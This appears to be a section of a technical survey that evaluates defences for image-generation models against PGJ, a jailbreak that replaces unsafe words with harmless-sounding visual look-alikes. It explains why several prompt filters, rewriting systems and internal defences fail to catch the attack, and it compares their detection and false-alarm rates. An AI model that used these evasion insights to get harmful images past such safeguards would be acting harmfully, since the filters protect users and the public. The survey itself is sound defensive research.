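Jin and colleagues measured a dozen prompt filters on 5,750 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. About a third of the harmful prompts came from the MMA-Diffusion attack and none from PGJ. Applied to the same million prompts, their rates give these approximate daily totals:

| Prompt filter | Attacks stopped, of 1,000 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 999,000 |
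| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | 156 | 15,500 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 438 | 1,400 |
| DistilBert text classifier | 635 | 22,200 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given examples | 766 | 66,700 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 835 | 146,000 |
| GPT-4o | 908 | 548,000 |

The keyword list is worse than OpenAI's service on both counts. Its advantage is speed, since it takes about a millisecond per prompt, compared with 17 to 31 milliseconds for the small classifiers. Llama-Guard-3, a language model built for moderation, was much slower at 1.4 seconds and caught none of the harmful prompts.

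A classifier learns from labelled examples which wordings go with unsafe requests, so it has little basis for flagging a harmless-sounding substitute such as "fruit juice". A language model can judge the whole scene, but Jin and colleagues instructed theirs only to check whether the prompt contains or requests certain kinds of content. A filter that first described the likely picture might catch more visual substitutes, but it would need to be tested separately on harmless prompts.

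Latent Guard flags prompts that are close in meaning to a listed concept. PGJ is designed to avoid this closeness and, unsurprisingly, every PGJ prompt passed the filter in the metaphor study. Adding PGJ's substitution phrases to the list would bring back the drawbacks of a blocklist.

GuardT2I has a different weakness. As *SafeGuider* explains, it uses a language model to turn the text encoder's output back into ordinary language. This works well against gibberish prompts, because a string that is meaningless to a reader but that the encoder treats as a forbidden concept should come out as a plain request for that concept. PGJ's prompts give the encoder no hidden concept to reveal. The encoder represents watermelon juice as watermelon juice, so the translation should also be "watermelon juice". That would explain why 78% of PGJ's prompts got through.

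### Rewriting instead of refusing

Some systems change a suspicious prompt so that the user still gets a picture. In SafeGuider, the text encoder adds an end token to every prompt, and the numbers it produces for that token carry information from all the words before it. A small neural network uses only those numbers to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, a search changes the prompt's tokens until the network classifies the new version as safe, while keeping the meaning as close as possible to the original.

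The SafeGuider paper reports attack success rates of at most 5.48%, but PGJ is not among the attacks it describes. *AEGIS* later tested SafeGuider on PGJ prompts, and 37% of the nudity prompts and 11% of the violence prompts still produced images that a detector flagged. One likely reason is that a prompt's final token differs most from that of harmless prompts when an attack inserts odd symbols, and PGJ prompts are ordinary sentences.

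VALOR, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, has three stages:

1. **Detection.** VALOR looks for forbidden words, for similarity in meaning to known unsafe phrases, and for improper combinations, such as a sexual performance in a parliament. It also looks for prohibitions, because an image model given "naked running is forbidden" may simply draw the running.
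2. **Rewriting.** A language model rewrites the flagged prompts, with different instructions for each kind of problem.
3. **Verification.** A checker inspects the picture. If it is unsafe, VALOR adds a request for a safe illustration style and generates the picture again.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on four other attacks and removed at least 98% of the unsafe content, but they did not test it on PGJ. VALOR's detection stage looks vulnerable because it relies on forbidden words and similarity in meaning, both of which PGJ avoids. The verification stage has a better chance of catching PGJ because it examines the picture. But VALOR then tries again with a style request added and the substitution phrase still in place, so the second picture could be an illustration of the same bloody-looking scene.

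Rewriting every prompt would avoid the detection problem. When the team tried this, they rewrote every unsafe prompt, but they also changed every harmless one. The full system had a false positive rate of 6.5% in that experiment, although the main results give 0% for what appears to be the same combination of models. VALOR also added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt.

### Internal defences

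An internal defence does not block requests, so its drawback is poorer or altered pictures. ESD retrains the image model to move away from what it would normally draw for a forbidden concept. SLD does not change the model, but steers each generation step away from a description of unsafe content. UCE edits the layers that connect words to images, so that forbidden words act like neutral ones. SafeGen changes layers that process only the image. ConceptPrune removes the neurons most responsible for a concept, and CAD does the same with attention heads, the small units that pass information between words and regions of the picture, or between regions.

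A defence tied to particular words should struggle with PGJ, which avoids those words, while one that acts on visual features should do better. *AEGIS* compares defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 89 PGJ prompts for nudity and 121 for violence, and measures the share of images that a detector flags. FID measures how far a model's pictures differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better.

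| Defence | Nudity | Violence | FID on harmless prompts (nudity setting) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | 0.65 | 68.6 |
| ESD | 0.80 | 0.30 | 69.4 |
| SLD-Strong | 0.55 | 0.05 | 72.8 |
| UCE | 0.30 | 0.15 | 110.4 |
| SafeGen | 0.24 | not tested | 67.6 |
| CAD | 0.12 | 0.12 | 68.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.11 | not tested | 72.3 |
| AEGIS | 0.03 | 0.00 | 69.0 |

The results fit the expected pattern only roughly. SAeUron, which also suppresses visual features, still let through 70% of the nudity prompts. UCE did better than expected from its mechanism, but it greatly reduced image quality.

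The nudity figures also need care, because the detector counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies, which made up more than half of its 252 detections on the unprotected model. If only genitals, buttocks and female breasts are counted, AEGIS and ConceptPrune have four detections each and CAD has eight. AEGIS's lead over the best older defences therefore comes mostly from fewer detections of bellies and armpits.

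### How AEGIS works

AEGIS looks for the attention heads through which a harmless-sounding prompt turns into a forbidden picture. It starts from an anchor, a plain description of the forbidden content. For each category, the team ran 60 PGJ prompts and 60 harmless ones through the model. At every layer and step, they recorded how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity for the anchor.

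They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using these similarities, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The layers that kept large weights were the informative ones, and a second round of training within those layers identified individual heads. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance. As a check, the team took the 100 strongest responses from the top five heads. Unsafe prompts produced 96 of them for violence and all 100 for nudity. For five random heads, the figures were 19 and 9.

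During generation, AEGIS changes the output of each selected head:

v′ = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

Here v is the head's output, ‖v‖ is its length, a is the head's output for the anchor, and â is the direction of a. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the directions of v and a match. When the output does not resemble the anchor, the gate ω is 0 and AEGIS changes nothing. As the resemblance grows, AEGIS pushes the output away from the anchor, with a strength set by α.

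The chosen settings make this gate almost a switch, although the paper presents it as a gradual response. With β at 0.01, a similarity of 0.005 gives half strength and 0.01 or more gives full strength. At full strength, the push is 4.5 times the length of the head's own output for violence and 6 times for nudity. Choosing the right heads is therefore essential. Applying the method to random heads ruined the pictures, raising FID above 260.

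### What the AEGIS results support

The team tested PGJ itself, using its method to build "visual synonym" prompts with substitutions written by a DeepSeek model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the success rate fell from 65% to 0% for violence and from 98% to 3% for nudity. The test used few prompts, so the 95% intervals for the lower rates run from 0% to 3% for violence and from 1% to 9% for nudity.

These results come from favourable conditions, because AEGIS found its heads using prompts from the same attack and language model as the test prompts. The team checked that no prompt appeared in both sets, but the same substitution phrases may well have recurred. Unseen attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time against AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it hadn't merely memorised phrases.

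ESD, an older method, came close to AEGIS when the team retrained it with PGJ prompts too. The attack's success rate against it fell to 0% in both categories. The paper says retraining clearly reduced image quality, but ESD's FID was 70.5, against 69.0 for AEGIS on nudity, a small gap compared with the damage UCE did. The sample pictures suggest that the retrained defences distort harmless look-alikes more, but the paper gives no figures for this. Much of AEGIS's advantage may therefore come from training on PGJ prompts.

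AEGIS was much less effective on FLUX.1, a newer model, where it cut PGJ's success rate from 85% to 40% for nudity and from 58% to 26% for violence. That was better than the four alternatives tested, but not enough to rely on alone. The team didn't test discrimination, illegal activity or privacy. An anchor for these categories would be harder to write because they have no typical appearance.

AEGIS had little effect on harmless pictures. On 1,000 ordinary captions, FID hardly changed with the defence against nudity and improved slightly with the defence against violence, and the match between picture and prompt fell by at most 2%. The team also tested harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a chef chopping tomatoes or a shop mannequin. AEGIS followed these prompts better than every other defence and better than the unprotected model. Chance may explain much of this result, because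 there were only five such prompts per category and a defence has no obvious reason to improve a model's accuracy. An operator with many users in cooking or medicine would need a larger test.

With AEGIS, generation took 3.99 seconds per image instead of 3.11, about 28% longer. AEGIS also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that buys image generation through another firm's API can't install it.

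### Repairing the picture as it forms

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) proposes inspecting the picture shortly before it is finished. A detector marks any unsafe region, a second model paints several replacements, and the system keeps the best one only if it improves safety without spoiling the picture. This should work on look-alikes, since the detector examines the picture as it forms, but in the paper's tests it missed 22% of nude images and 11% of violent ones. A harmless picture needs only a quick inspection at each checked step, while a repair takes seven or eight seconds per step on older models and about 20 on FLUX.1.

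*GuardPaint* lists PGJ among the attacks it stopped, but the method it describes uses opposites of concepts to optimise a prompt's numerical representation. It also cites Ma and colleagues, who published a different attack. The success rates without the defence come from *JailbreakDiffBench*, whose supplement describes the real PGJ, including the watermelon juice example. *GuardPaint* cites an unrelated paper for *JailbreakDiffBench*, so the reference to Ma and colleagues may also be a mistake.

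The "before" figures are therefore for PGJ, and the "after" figures probably are too. But if Dhoot and colleagues ran the other attack to get the "after" figures, the comparison is meaningless. Until they clarify which attack they ran, their results shouldn't count as evidence about PGJ.

### Image filters

PGJ's wording hides nothing from an image filter, but the filter can still fail for other reasons. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that image classifiers missed 4.1% to 36% of nude and sexual images when the surrounding scene changed. They studied a different attack, but PGJ also changes parts of a scene, so an operator should test the filter on varied scenes.

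Each picture must be generated before the filter can check it, which takes computing power. The filter may also withhold innocent pictures of things that resemble something forbidden, such as spilled juice or stage make-up.

### Refuse, rewrite or check the picture

Suppose the invented service from the start of this section uses GPT-4o as its image filter. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o caught 86% of unsafe images and flagged 2.9% of harmless ones. The table assumes that every attack would produce an unsafe picture and that the two filters make their mistakes independently. The PGJ column also assumes that all 1,000 attacks use PGJ and that the prompt filter catches only half of them, which is about GPT-4o-mini's best result.

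| Policy | Attacks stopped | If all use PGJ | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse flagged prompts | 900 | 500 | 9,990 |
| Rewrite flagged prompts | up to 900 | up to 500 | 0 (9,990 altered) |
| Check pictures from flagged prompts only | 774 | 430 | 290 |
| Check every picture, no prompt filter | 860 | 860 | 28,971 |
| Refuse flagged prompts and check all other pictures | 986 | 930 | 38,671 |

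Rewriting a flagged prompt inconveniences innocent users less than refusing it, but stops no more attacks, because both depend on the same prompt filter. If the system acts on a flagged prompt only when the image filter also flags the resulting image, almost all innocent users are unaffected. This is a good trade-off against ordinary attacks, but the combination stops only 430 of the 1,000 PGJ attacks, because the prompt filter doesn't flag 500 of them and the image filter misses 70 of the rest.

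A service that wants to defend against PGJ therefore has to check every picture, which makes the image filter's false positive rate the most important figure in the table. To keep the extra refusals in the last row below 1,000 a day, that rate would have to fall from 2.9% to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold for withholding a picture would lower the rate but also let more unsafe pictures through. The operator could instead generate a new picture when the filter flags one, as VALOR does, so that a false alarm means a few seconds' wait for the user rather than a refusal.
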